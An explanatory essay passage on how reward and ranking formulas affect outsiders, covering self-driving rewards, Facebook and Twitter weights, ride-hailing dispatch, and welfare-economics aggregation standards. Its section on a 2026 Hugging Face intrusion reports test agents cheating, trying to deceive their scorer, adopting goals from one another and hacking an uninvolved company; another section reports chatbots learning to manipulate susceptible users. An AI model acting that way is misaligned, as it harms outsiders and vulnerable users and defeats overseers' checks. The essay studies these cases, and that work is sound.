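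The trained cars didn't necessarily crash at these rates. A crash usually ends the trip and forfeits the rest of the reward, so a car that can arrive safely still has a reason to do so. The calculation shows only how much crash risk a reward would allow if the car couldn't avoid it. It also depends on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where safety standards for real roads don't apply. The researchers who designed the rewards also had a practical reason for mild penalties, because heavy penalties for crashing may teach a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

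All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove. On a real road, other people would also have a stake in how it drives. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, and nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents. A faster trip puts both the passenger and a cyclist beside the car at some risk, but only the passenger benefits. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward serves such a mixed group.

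### Driverless vehicles on public roads

These rewards were used in research, and the makers of deployed vehicles don't disclose theirs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published some research. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a driving policy to copy human drivers and also penalised it for collisions and for leaving the road. But the paper doesn't show what rewards the taxis use.

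The safety record of those taxis is very different from the rates that Knox and colleagues calculated. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with human driving in the same areas and found that the Waymo cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo employs most of the researchers, though they relied on crash reports that companies must file with the government. If the estimate is roughly right, pedestrians have benefited from a system whose objective they had no say in choosing.

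Uber also made choices that put outsiders at risk. In March 2018 one of its test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The delay spared passengers some jolts but left the car one second less to brake for people in front of it. The safety driver, who was looking at her phone, was also at fault.

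In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll slowly through stop signs when no other road users were nearby. Drivers could select the "assertive" setting that allowed this, but pedestrians had no say in it. Tesla said it knew of no crashes that the feature had caused. Both companies' decisions traded one group's convenience against another group's safety. Because engineers programmed these behaviours directly, the two cases are evidence of how companies make such trade-offs, but not of the effects of a learned reward.

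### Points for comments and anger

For social media, journalists and researchers know some of the actual weights. A feed typically ranks posts with a formula of the form

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{response } i)$$

where each $P$ is a predicted probability that the user will respond in a certain way, and each $w$ is a weight that the company chooses. Strictly speaking, this is a ranking formula and not a reward for a reinforcement learning agent. But the weights do the same job, because they determine what the system counts as success.

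In 2017 Facebook began to count an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported this in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. Facebook reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. One employee warned at the time that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse.

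In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. According to Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the Wall Street Journal, a like was worth one point, a reaction or a share without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. A post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post with ten likes, five angry reactions and three long comments from people arguing with each other would earn 125.

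Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. In an internal Facebook report that Hagey and Horwitz quote, a political party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. The formula gave no weight to civility, and the party gave it up for something the formula rewarded, much as the omitted-attributes theorem would suggest. Poles who had never opened Facebook still had to live with angrier politics. However, the estimate came from the party itself, and politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their tone.

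Facebook's later changes to the weights provide better evidence. The company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of an angry reaction to zero. The Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and less violent content, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. This is fairly direct evidence that a single weight affected what people saw, although outsiders have only the company's internal summary of the result. It also suggests that for three years the weight had made content worse while adding very little to users' activity.

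Facebook disputed the broader story. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the 2018 change, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, which doesn't fit the idea that he made it to hold their attention. In 2021 he said it was illogical to claim that the company pushes anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts. A spokesman said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't address whether the weights made the divisions worse.

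### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Twitter published its weights in the spring of 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought the company:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the tweet's author then responds to | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as muting the author | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

A hypothetical tweet mocks a local shopkeeper. A user has a 10 percent chance of liking it, a 4 percent chance of replying, a 1 percent chance of replying and hearing back from the author, and a 0.05 percent chance of reporting it. Its score is $0.05 + 0.54 + 0.75 - 0.18$, or about 1.16. A friendly tweet with a 30 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.29. The shopkeeper could object by reporting the tweet, but only if he has an account, and his report would count no more than a stranger's.

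Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the effects of Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets in each user's personalised feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets of tweets. Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment rules out the possibility that the feeds differ only because angrier people choose the personalised one.

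Of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Readers said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets, even though its formula was built on users' own behaviour. The people targeted by the hostility had even less reason to want those tweets.

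Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. Ranking by stated preferences instead of clicks would therefore help targets of abuse, but might make users more insular.

The audit shows that the ranking changes what people see, but it doesn't measure the effect on society. Two experiments come closer, with different results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't change measurably. Other researchers later noted that Facebook had temporarily changed its normal algorithm during part of the study, which makes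 the comparison harder to interpret. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 campaign. Seeing more or fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Two points is a small effect for one person, though it could add up if a platform applied it to everyone for years. Nobody has measured the effect on people who don't use these platforms, which would be very hard to do because there is no comparable country without social media.

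Twitter doesn't appear to have answered the audit directly. In January 2025 Musk wrote that the platform was pushing too much negativity and that its goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". This would be a better proxy than watch time because it subtracts the time users regret spending, but it still wouldn't count the shopkeeper's regrets.

### What dispatch algorithms optimise

Ride-hailing companies have described their rewards more openly, probably because they are proud of the engineering. Harvard's *Designing Reward Functions*, a set of slides for a reinforcement learning course, lists four possible goals for such a service: the most money for the company, the highest hourly pay for drivers, the most rides per hour, or the least distance travelled per day. Each goal favours different people. Rewarding rides per hour encourages short trips, so passengers on the edge of town may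 wait longer. Minimising distance would please residents who are tired of traffic, but if that were the only goal, the best policy would be to give no rides.

DiDi, the largest ride-hailing company in China, chose fares. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) describe its system in *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms*. It learns a value $V$ for each place and time, which estimates the fares that a driver there can expect to collect in the rest of the day. A possible match between a driver and a passenger then scores

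$$\text{fare} + \gamma^{k}\, V(\text{destination}) - V(\text{current place})$$

where $k$ is the length of the trip in time steps, and the algorithm picks the combination of matches with the highest total.

Suppose a passenger will pay 12 yuan for a trip to the airport, and $\gamma$ is 1. The value of being at the airport is 25. One driver is in the busy centre, where the value is 30, and another is in a quiet suburb, where it is 10. The match scores 7 for the central driver and 27 for the suburban one, so the suburban driver gets the trip. This is sensible because the central driver will soon find another passenger. An algorithm that picked the nearest driver would not account for the drivers' prospects of finding other passengers.

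Xu and colleagues reported gains of 0.5 to 5 percent in total fares and completed trips, depending on the city. Lyft published a comparable account in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2024). Its system estimates drivers' future earnings and updates them in real time. Lyft says the system allowed drivers to serve millions more riders a year and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

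To test the system, Lyft alternated between the old and new algorithms in the same city at different times. Running both at once would have biased the result because they would have competed for the same drivers. The alternation makes the effect on revenue and rides easier to trace to the algorithm than almost any effect in the roads and social media cases, though the figures come from Lyft, which has a financial interest in the results.

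The effect on individual drivers is much less clear. Both systems add up earnings or fares across all drivers, regardless of who earns them. If two drivers each earn 100 a day and a new algorithm changes this to 130 and 80, the total rises by 5 percent, which would count as an excellent result even though one driver has lost a fifth of her income. Total fares also include the company's cut, which is set separately. And if higher earnings attract more drivers, each may get fewer trips.

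The outside evidence about pay concerns a different company and algorithm. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. After Uber introduced variable pricing there in 2023, these drivers' average income before costs fell from more than £22 an hour to just over £19, while Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent. Uber said it didn't recognise the figures. The drivers volunteered their data, and comparing pay before and after the change can't rule out other causes, such as an increase in the number of drivers. The study isn't evidence that learned dispatch lowered anyone's pay, but it is a reason to ask Lyft and DiDi for similar data.

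Drivers use the app and can leave the company, but other people stuck in the same traffic don't have that option. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) estimated that weekday traffic delays in San Francisco grew by 62 percent between 2010 and 2016, and would have grown by only 22 percent without ride-hailing. Their estimate covers ride-hailing as a whole, not the separate effect of dispatch rewards, and better matching might even reduce congestion by cutting the distance cars travel empty. But neither DiDi's formula nor Lyft's estimate of drivers' earnings includes a term for other people's delays.

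### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a collection of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could attack software. AI agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other organisations and had no part in the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

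According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. The known damage was small compared with what 700 agents might have done, but Hugging Face still had to investigate and repair its systems because of another company's experiment.

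Two parties determined how the agents were scored. The makers of ExploitGym wrote the tasks, which require an agent to retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof of success, and OpenAI built its own version of the program that checked the results. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, and METR notes that some were unintentionally impossible. An agent could not honestly succeed at an impossible task, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

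METR concluded that the attack grew out of efforts to deceive the scorer. Many agents had already found the right flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. They seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, confirms in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning, though some agents were looking for solutions to specific tasks.

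Other accounts put more weight on the agents' search for answers. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, and Hugging Face's investigators also believed that the attacker wanted reference solutions. METR's account is probably more reliable on motive, because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face mainly had to infer intentions from actions on its own servers. The accounts also differ less than they seem to, since OpenAI agrees that speculation about the scorer kept many agents attacking days after they had found their flags.

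The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so attacking Hugging Face did nothing to improve their scores. This makes it harder to simply blame the reward. An agent can harm outsiders in pursuit of points that don't exist, and a designer who studied only the scoring program would have found nothing in it that favoured an attack.

If a reward is responsible, it more likely came from the models' earlier training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that attempts to cheat by probing the limits of the test environment had become more frequent. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that trained the same model with a different reward to see whether the behaviour disappeared. It also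 names other causes, including the agents' habit of adopting goals from one another.

METR couldn't settle the matter either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR says this hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

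OpenAI had also decided to run the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails in those products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Hugging Face therefore depended on OpenAI's decisions about what to reward and how closely to watch the test, and it knew nothing about either decision.

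California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. It calls the attack one of at least 80 cyber incidents, though IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 attacks succeeded. Bonta wants a court order and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations. They concern safeguards and monitoring, so Bonta may be able to win without proving which reward led to the attack.

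### When a minority of users is susceptible

A system's users can also divide into groups with opposing interests. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models. The conversations included emotional support, help with bookings and questions about politics. Some simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, meaning they gave high ratings to answers that flattered or misled them.

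The chatbots learned to identify susceptible users from clues in the conversation. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, a chatbot could learn to manipulate them while treating the rest normally. In one conversation, a chatbot told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through his week.

Simple arithmetic explains why training can lead to this. Suppose that ordinary users give an honest answer 8 out of 10 and a manipulative one 3, while susceptible users give 6 and 9. With 2 percent susceptible users, the average ratings are:

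| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 7.96 |
| Manipulates everyone | 3.12 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 8.02 |

Neither group is named in the reward, and no designer has to intend the difference in treatment. The difference can arise if the chatbot can detect who will reward which answer. The gain of 0.06 is tiny, but it can still affect what the chatbot learns if there are enough conversations.

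Simulated users are probably easier to fool than people, and they gave their ratings before any bad advice could have consequences. The experiment therefore shows that such targeting can emerge, but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent it by adding safety training and having another model filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

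This kind of harm would also be harder to notice than the flattery in the GPT-4o episode, which many users could see. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a panel of 20 randomly chosen testers has a two-in-three chance of including none of them, in which case all 20 could honestly report that the chatbot had treated them well.

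## Weighing gains to one group against losses to another

Suppose a navigation agent learns to send drivers down a quiet street. Its 900 users each gain 2 units a week from shorter journeys, and the street's 100 residents, none of whom use it, each lose 10 units to noise and fumes. The gains total 1,800 and the losses 1,000, for a net gain of 800. If the same losses fell evenly on the users instead, perhaps as wear on their cars, each user would lose about 1.11 units and still end up about 0.89 ahead, so all 900 could agree to the agent. The net gain is 800 in both cases, but in the first, the residents bear all the losses and receive none of the gains.

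Economists and philosophers have several standards for judging such a case. In the table, $\Delta_i$ is the change for person $i$, $w_i$ is the weight on that change, and $u_i$ is how well off the person is.

| Standard | Formula | Verdict on the agent | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto test | $\Delta_i \ge 0$ for everyone, and $\Delta_i > 0$ for someone | Fails | Whether each person gains or loses |
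| Kaldor-Hicks test | Money gains exceed money losses | Passes, 1,800 to 1,000 | What each change is worth to each person in money |
| Plain sum | $\sum_i \Delta_i > 0$ | Passes, at +800 | The size of each change on a common scale of welfare |
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i \Delta_i > 0$ | Fails if a resident's unit counts more than 1.8 times a user's | The same, plus a weight for each person |
| Priority to the worst off | $\min_i u_i$ rises | Depends on who is worst off | How well off everyone is before and after |

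### Unanimity and compensation

A change passes the Pareto test if somebody gains and nobody loses. The test never compares one person with another, and a change that passes is hard to dispute. But few changes pass, since one resident with a trivial loss can block a benefit to millions. The test also protects whatever is already in place. Once the agent is running, switching it off would make 900 users worse off, so that change fails too. A company that deploys first can therefore use the test to defend traffic that would have failed it before deployment.

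Nicholas Kaldor, in *Welfare Propositions of Economics and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1939), and John Hicks, in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), wanted a test that would approve more changes. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be ahead. For this test, the units have to be money. If a unit is a pound, each user could pay £1.11 a week into a fund that could give each resident £10. Every user would still be 89 pence ahead, the same as if the users had borne the loss themselves.

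The test requires only that the payment be possible. Kaldor discussed the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper at the expense of landlords, and he thought that whether to compensate them was a political question that an economist could not settle. The residents are no worse off if the navigation company's users pay them, but otherwise they are still £10 a week worse off, even though the users could have paid.

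The answer can also depend on who has to pay whom. Suppose each of the 100 residents would want £20 a week to put up with the traffic but could afford only £10 to prevent it. If the users have to compensate the residents, the agent fails the test, because compensation would take £2,000 and the users gain only £1,800. If the residents have to pay the users to give up the agent, it passes, because the residents can raise only £1,000. So a test meant to avoid ethical judgments still requires one about whether the residents are entitled to a quiet street.

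### Sums, weights and the worst off

A plain sum of welfare also gives 800, but it implies more than the Kaldor-Hicks test does. It assumes that a unit is the same amount of welfare for everyone, and it ranks the outcome as better whether or not anyone compensates the losers. The sum is the simplest social welfare function, a rule that combines many people's welfare into one ranking of outcomes.

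A weighted sum allows some people's gains and losses to count for more. With a weight of $w_u$ on users and $w_r$ on residents, the total is

$$W = 1{,}800\,w_u - 1{,}000\,w_r$$

and it turns negative when $w_r/w_u$ exceeds 1.8. Someone might weight the residents more heavily because they are poorer, so that a pound matters more to them, or because they are already worse off in other ways. These are different reasons. The first corrects a money measure so that it tracks welfare better, while the second gives extra importance to welfare itself when it goes to somebody who has little.

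The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities in a society's basic institutions should benefit its least advantaged members. Economists often turn this into a rule for any decision, called maximin, which picks the outcome where the worst-off person is best off. Derek Parfit described a milder view in *Equality or Priority?* (1991), on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express Parfit's idea is to add up the square roots of people's welfare. If the users start at 50, the results are:

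| Residents start at | Lowest level of welfare | Change in the sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Rises from 50 to 52 | +72 |
| 40 | Falls from 40 to 30 | +41 |
| 20 | Falls from 20 to 10 | −5 |

The gains and losses are the same in every row, so a log of the changes is not enough to apply either rule. Maximin rejects the agent whenever the residents are the worse-off group, even if there are a million users. People who reject maximin usually do so because it gives no weight to everyone else. The square-root rule does depend on the number of users, but somebody has to choose how steeply the priority falls, and a cube root or a logarithm would give different turning points.

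A plain sum and maximin also rank the outcomes differently in the water example in which one village lost all of its 28 units to the other two. Total welfare ended slightly higher, but the lowest welfare fell from 1 to 0.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

All but the first two standards in the table require comparing the users' welfare with the residents'. Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubted that this could be done scientifically. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he recalled a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's arithmetic because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could not see how any observation would refute him. Robbins still wanted policymakers to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but regarded this as an ethical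 assumption.

If a scale correctly predicts all of a resident's choices, including her choices between gambles, then doubling every number on it gives a new scale that predicts exactly the same choices. But if each resident's loss counts as 20 instead of 10, the total falls from +800 to −200. We therefore can't determine from people's choices which scale to use when adding up their gains and losses.

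John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of adding up people's utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences and society's ranking obey the usual rules for choosing between gambles, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. He proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

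For equal weights, Harsanyi relied on a thought experiment. An impartial observer chooses as if she had the same chance of turning out to be any of the people affected, with that person's tastes and circumstances. For the navigation agent, she expects

$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0.8$$

so she accepts it. To do this, she has to imagine being a resident who hates noise, which Harsanyi thought people do all the time. He argued that differences in how people react have causes, such as upbringing and biology, so that someone who understood those causes could compare reactions in principle.

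Rawls objected that Harsanyi's reasoning extends one person's choice to a whole society. Someone who takes a gamble could receive either the gain or the loss. But the residents never had a chance of being users, and the observer only imagines that they did.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed that rough comparisons can often settle a question. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he pointed out that we can say the Romans as a whole were worse off when Rome burned, even if Nero enjoyed it, without knowing exactly how his pleasure compares with anyone else's misery. If we're confident only that a resident's unit is worth between half and one and a half times a user's, the agent's total lies between +300 and +1,300, so it passes. If the range is one to three times, the total lies between −1,200 and +800, and we can't tell whether it passes.

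Sen's approach seems about right for rewards. Nobody can measure a weight of 1.8 precisely, but many trade-offs aren't close enough to need that precision. Sen also warned that people who have been deprived for a long time may lower their hopes and report being fairly content. Residents who have lived beside a motorway for years might say that a little more traffic hardly bothers them, even if it damages their health. A satisfaction survey would then understate their loss, which is one reason Sen preferred to look at what people are able to do and be.

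### Weights in government guidance

Governments have to compare people anyway, and some publish the formula. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guidance on assessing proposals, says that analysts may weight each group's gains and losses by

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{median income of the national population}}{\text{median income of the group}}\right)^{1.3}$$

after adjusting incomes for household size. The exponent estimates how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer.

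Suppose the national median is £30,000, the users' is £36,000 and the residents' is £24,000. A user's pound then counts as 0.79 and a resident's as 1.34. The weighted gains are about 1,420 and the weighted losses about 1,337, so the agent just passes. If the residents' median were £22,000, their weight would rise to 1.50, the weighted losses would be about 1,497, and the agent would fail.

The exponent can matter as much as the incomes. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible and recommend 1.25. The agent fails when the residents' income, as a share of the users', drops below these levels:

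| Exponent | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 56 percent |
| 1.25 | 62 percent |
| 1.3 | 64 percent |
| 1.5 | 68 percent |

With residents on £22,700, the agent would fail at 1.3 and pass at 1.25. A result this fragile isn't a good basis for a decision, and Treasury rules help to expose such cases. Analysts must show weighted results next to unweighted ones and calculate switching values for their preferred option, which are the values at which an assumption would reverse the conclusion. The residents' 1.8 is a switching value. It is also the agent's benefit-cost ratio (1,800 divided by 1,000), and HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) says that no such ratio is enough by itself to judge value for money.

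Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed what it saw as stronger encouragement to use distributional weights in the new edition. But the weights are hard to use. Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, reports on a project that the Department for Transport commissioned from the University of Leeds and the consultancy Systra. The researchers found the case for weights persuasive, but only a handful of British transport models divide travellers by income. The available income data were also too coarse for most transport models.

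It is also hard to find out who ends up with a gain or loss. A faster train may first benefit the tenants near a station, but if their rents go up, their landlords receive part of the benefit. Batley's team tried to estimate how much of the benefit passes to others this way but could not produce usable figures. Likewise, if traffic lowers rents on the residential street, the landlords bear some of the loss, and a weight based on the tenants' income would be wrong for that part. Batley adds that officials around the world rarely use such weights, and that nobody uses them officially in transport.

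In the United States, federal guidance now provides less support for weighting. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the guidance on analysing regulations, allowed weights and suggested an exponent of 1.4. The Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, so that decision makers can consider this alongside the total. The Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) likewise restored the 1992 guidance on federal spending. The 1992 guidance justifies maximising net benefits on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers, though analysts should say whether any compensation takes place. An American agency that judged the navigation agent under these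 rules would report +800 and note that the residents lose.

Even where officials use them, income weights leave out a great deal, such as whether a resident has asthma or works nights. If the street were rich and the drivers poor, the weights would make the residents' losses count for less, which may be reasonable for money but seems wrong for lung disease. The guidance also limits whose welfare counts at all. The Green Book defines social value as the value a proposal brings to residents of the United Kingdom. If the 100 residents lived abroad, their 1,000 units of loss would drop out and the agent's total would rise from 800 to 1,800. The 2023 American guidance had explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Geographic limits matter for AI agents because a company can deploy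 one in dozens of countries at once. These documents don't require the company to use weights, or even to add up the losses, when it chooses a reward.

### Rights as limits on trade-offs

Enough users can outweigh the residents in a sum, however heavily it weights the residents. If a unit lost by a resident counts five times as much as a unit gained by a user, 2,501 users gaining 2 units each are enough. Many people think some losses shouldn't be traded off this way.

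In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. A person setting an agent's rewards who accepts these constraints would look for the highest total benefit among the options that violate nobody's rights. Such constraints resemble the hard limits that a single reward can't always express.

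To apply the view, one needs to know what the agent did to the residents and whether they agreed to it, which the 10-unit figure doesn't show. It's doubtful that residents have a right to keep lawful traffic off a public road. If the agent had instead routed lorries across their gardens or leaked their medical records, their claim would be much stronger, even if each still lost 10 units.

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguish rights protected by a property rule, which nobody may take without the owner's consent, from rights protected by a liability rule, which others may take if they pay damages that a court sets. The users could go ahead for £1,000 a week under a liability rule, but a property rule would require 100 separate agreements, and the last resident to sign could demand most of the £800 surplus. Requiring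 consent gives residents power, but when many people have to agree, one of them can block a change that all the others want.

Absolute limits are hardest to defend when a great deal is at stake. If an agent could stop a dam from failing only by breaking into one person's computer, few people would want it to respect her property and let a town's residents drown. Nozick recognised this problem and left open whether people may violate rights to avert a catastrophe. If they may, somebody has to decide how bad the catastrophe must be. Large enough gains can then outweigh a right, but they must be much larger than a simple sum of gains and losses would require. Rights would still limit how agents may be rewarded in most cases, because very few rewards involve stakes that high.

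### Comparing complaints one at a time

T. M. Scanlon rejects summing for a different reason. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an action is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it would mean for individuals, and those with small complaints can't combine them to outweigh one person's large complaint.

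In Scanlon's example, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television transmitter room and is giving him very painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million, because no viewer's disappointment comes close to what Jones is suffering.

For the navigation agent, a resident can complain of losing 10 if it runs, and a user can complain of missing out on 2 if it doesn't. The resident's complaint is stronger, so the agent should not run as it is. The method becomes more useful when there's another option. Suppose a version that avoids the street at night would give each user 0.9 and cost each resident 1:

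| Option | Largest user complaint | Largest resident complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as it is | 0 | 10 | 800 |
| Agent that avoids the street at night | 1.1 | 1 | 710 |
| No agent | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Here a person's complaint against an option is how much worse it is for them than their best option. The largest complaint against the night-time version is 1.1, which is lower than for any other option, although the original is better by 90 units on a plain sum. Someone must still judge that a loss of 10 for a resident is worse than a loss of 2 for a user, so Robbins's doubts apply to Scanlon's approach too. But Scanlon needs to know only which of two losses is larger, and people can often tell that without an exact scale.

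The method is hard to defend when the complaints are nearly equal. Suppose each user stood to gain 9 units instead of 2. The total gain would be 8,100 against a loss of 1,000, but the method would still favor the residents because each has a complaint of 10. It would do so even with one resident and a million users. Scanlon himself argued that the number of people affected can break a tie when the individual losses are equal, for instance when we can save either one life or five.

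In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise in which claims can be added together only if each is large enough relative to the strongest competing claim. If the cut-off were half, the users' gains of 2 would not count against a resident's 10, while gains of 9 would count in full. This matches common reactions to both cases, but the result changes abruptly at the cut-off. At 4.9 units each, the users' gains wouldn't count however many users there were, and at 5.1 each, 900 of them would easily outweigh the 100 residents. A complete theory would have to explain why a difference of 0.2 units matters so much. The rule may still be a decent way for a reward setter to notice when many tiny gains are hiding a few serious losses.

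### When the loss is only a risk

In the example so far, each resident loses 10 units for certain. Suppose each instead faces a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, perhaps in a collision. The expected loss per resident is still 10, so a plain sum of expected gains and losses still gives 800. But if the risks are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one resident loses 1,000.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of technology, thinks expected totals don't capture what is wrong with this. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Motorists, for example, endanger each other, but each of them also gets to travel. The residents who don't use the navigation agent bear its risks without such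 a benefit, so they could object even in a year when nobody gets hurt.

A strict requirement of consent would make ordinary life impossible, because almost everything people do puts some stranger at slight risk. Hansson's exception is meant to prevent this, but it shifts most of the argument to what counts as a fair system. A company could say that the residents benefit from other AI products or from cheaper deliveries, and a resident could reply that nobody asked her if she wanted that bargain.

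We can also judge an agent's effects by people's prospects beforehand or by what finally happens to them. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent that gives each of them 2 units and a 0.1 percent chance of losing 1,000. Each can expect to be 1 unit ahead, so all of them could reasonably accept it, even though on average one person will suffer badly. Johann Frick defends judging by prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), where mass vaccination is a central example. Judging only by results could rule out a vaccine that improves every child's prospects, because somebody will have a severe reaction.

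But prospects depend on what people know. If the company could tell from its data which user would lose 1,000, she would have a complaint of 998 against everyone else's 2, even though the outcome would be the same. A rule based on prospects gives a company a reason not to find out who would lose. One way to reduce this problem would be to judge prospects by what the company could have found out at reasonable cost.

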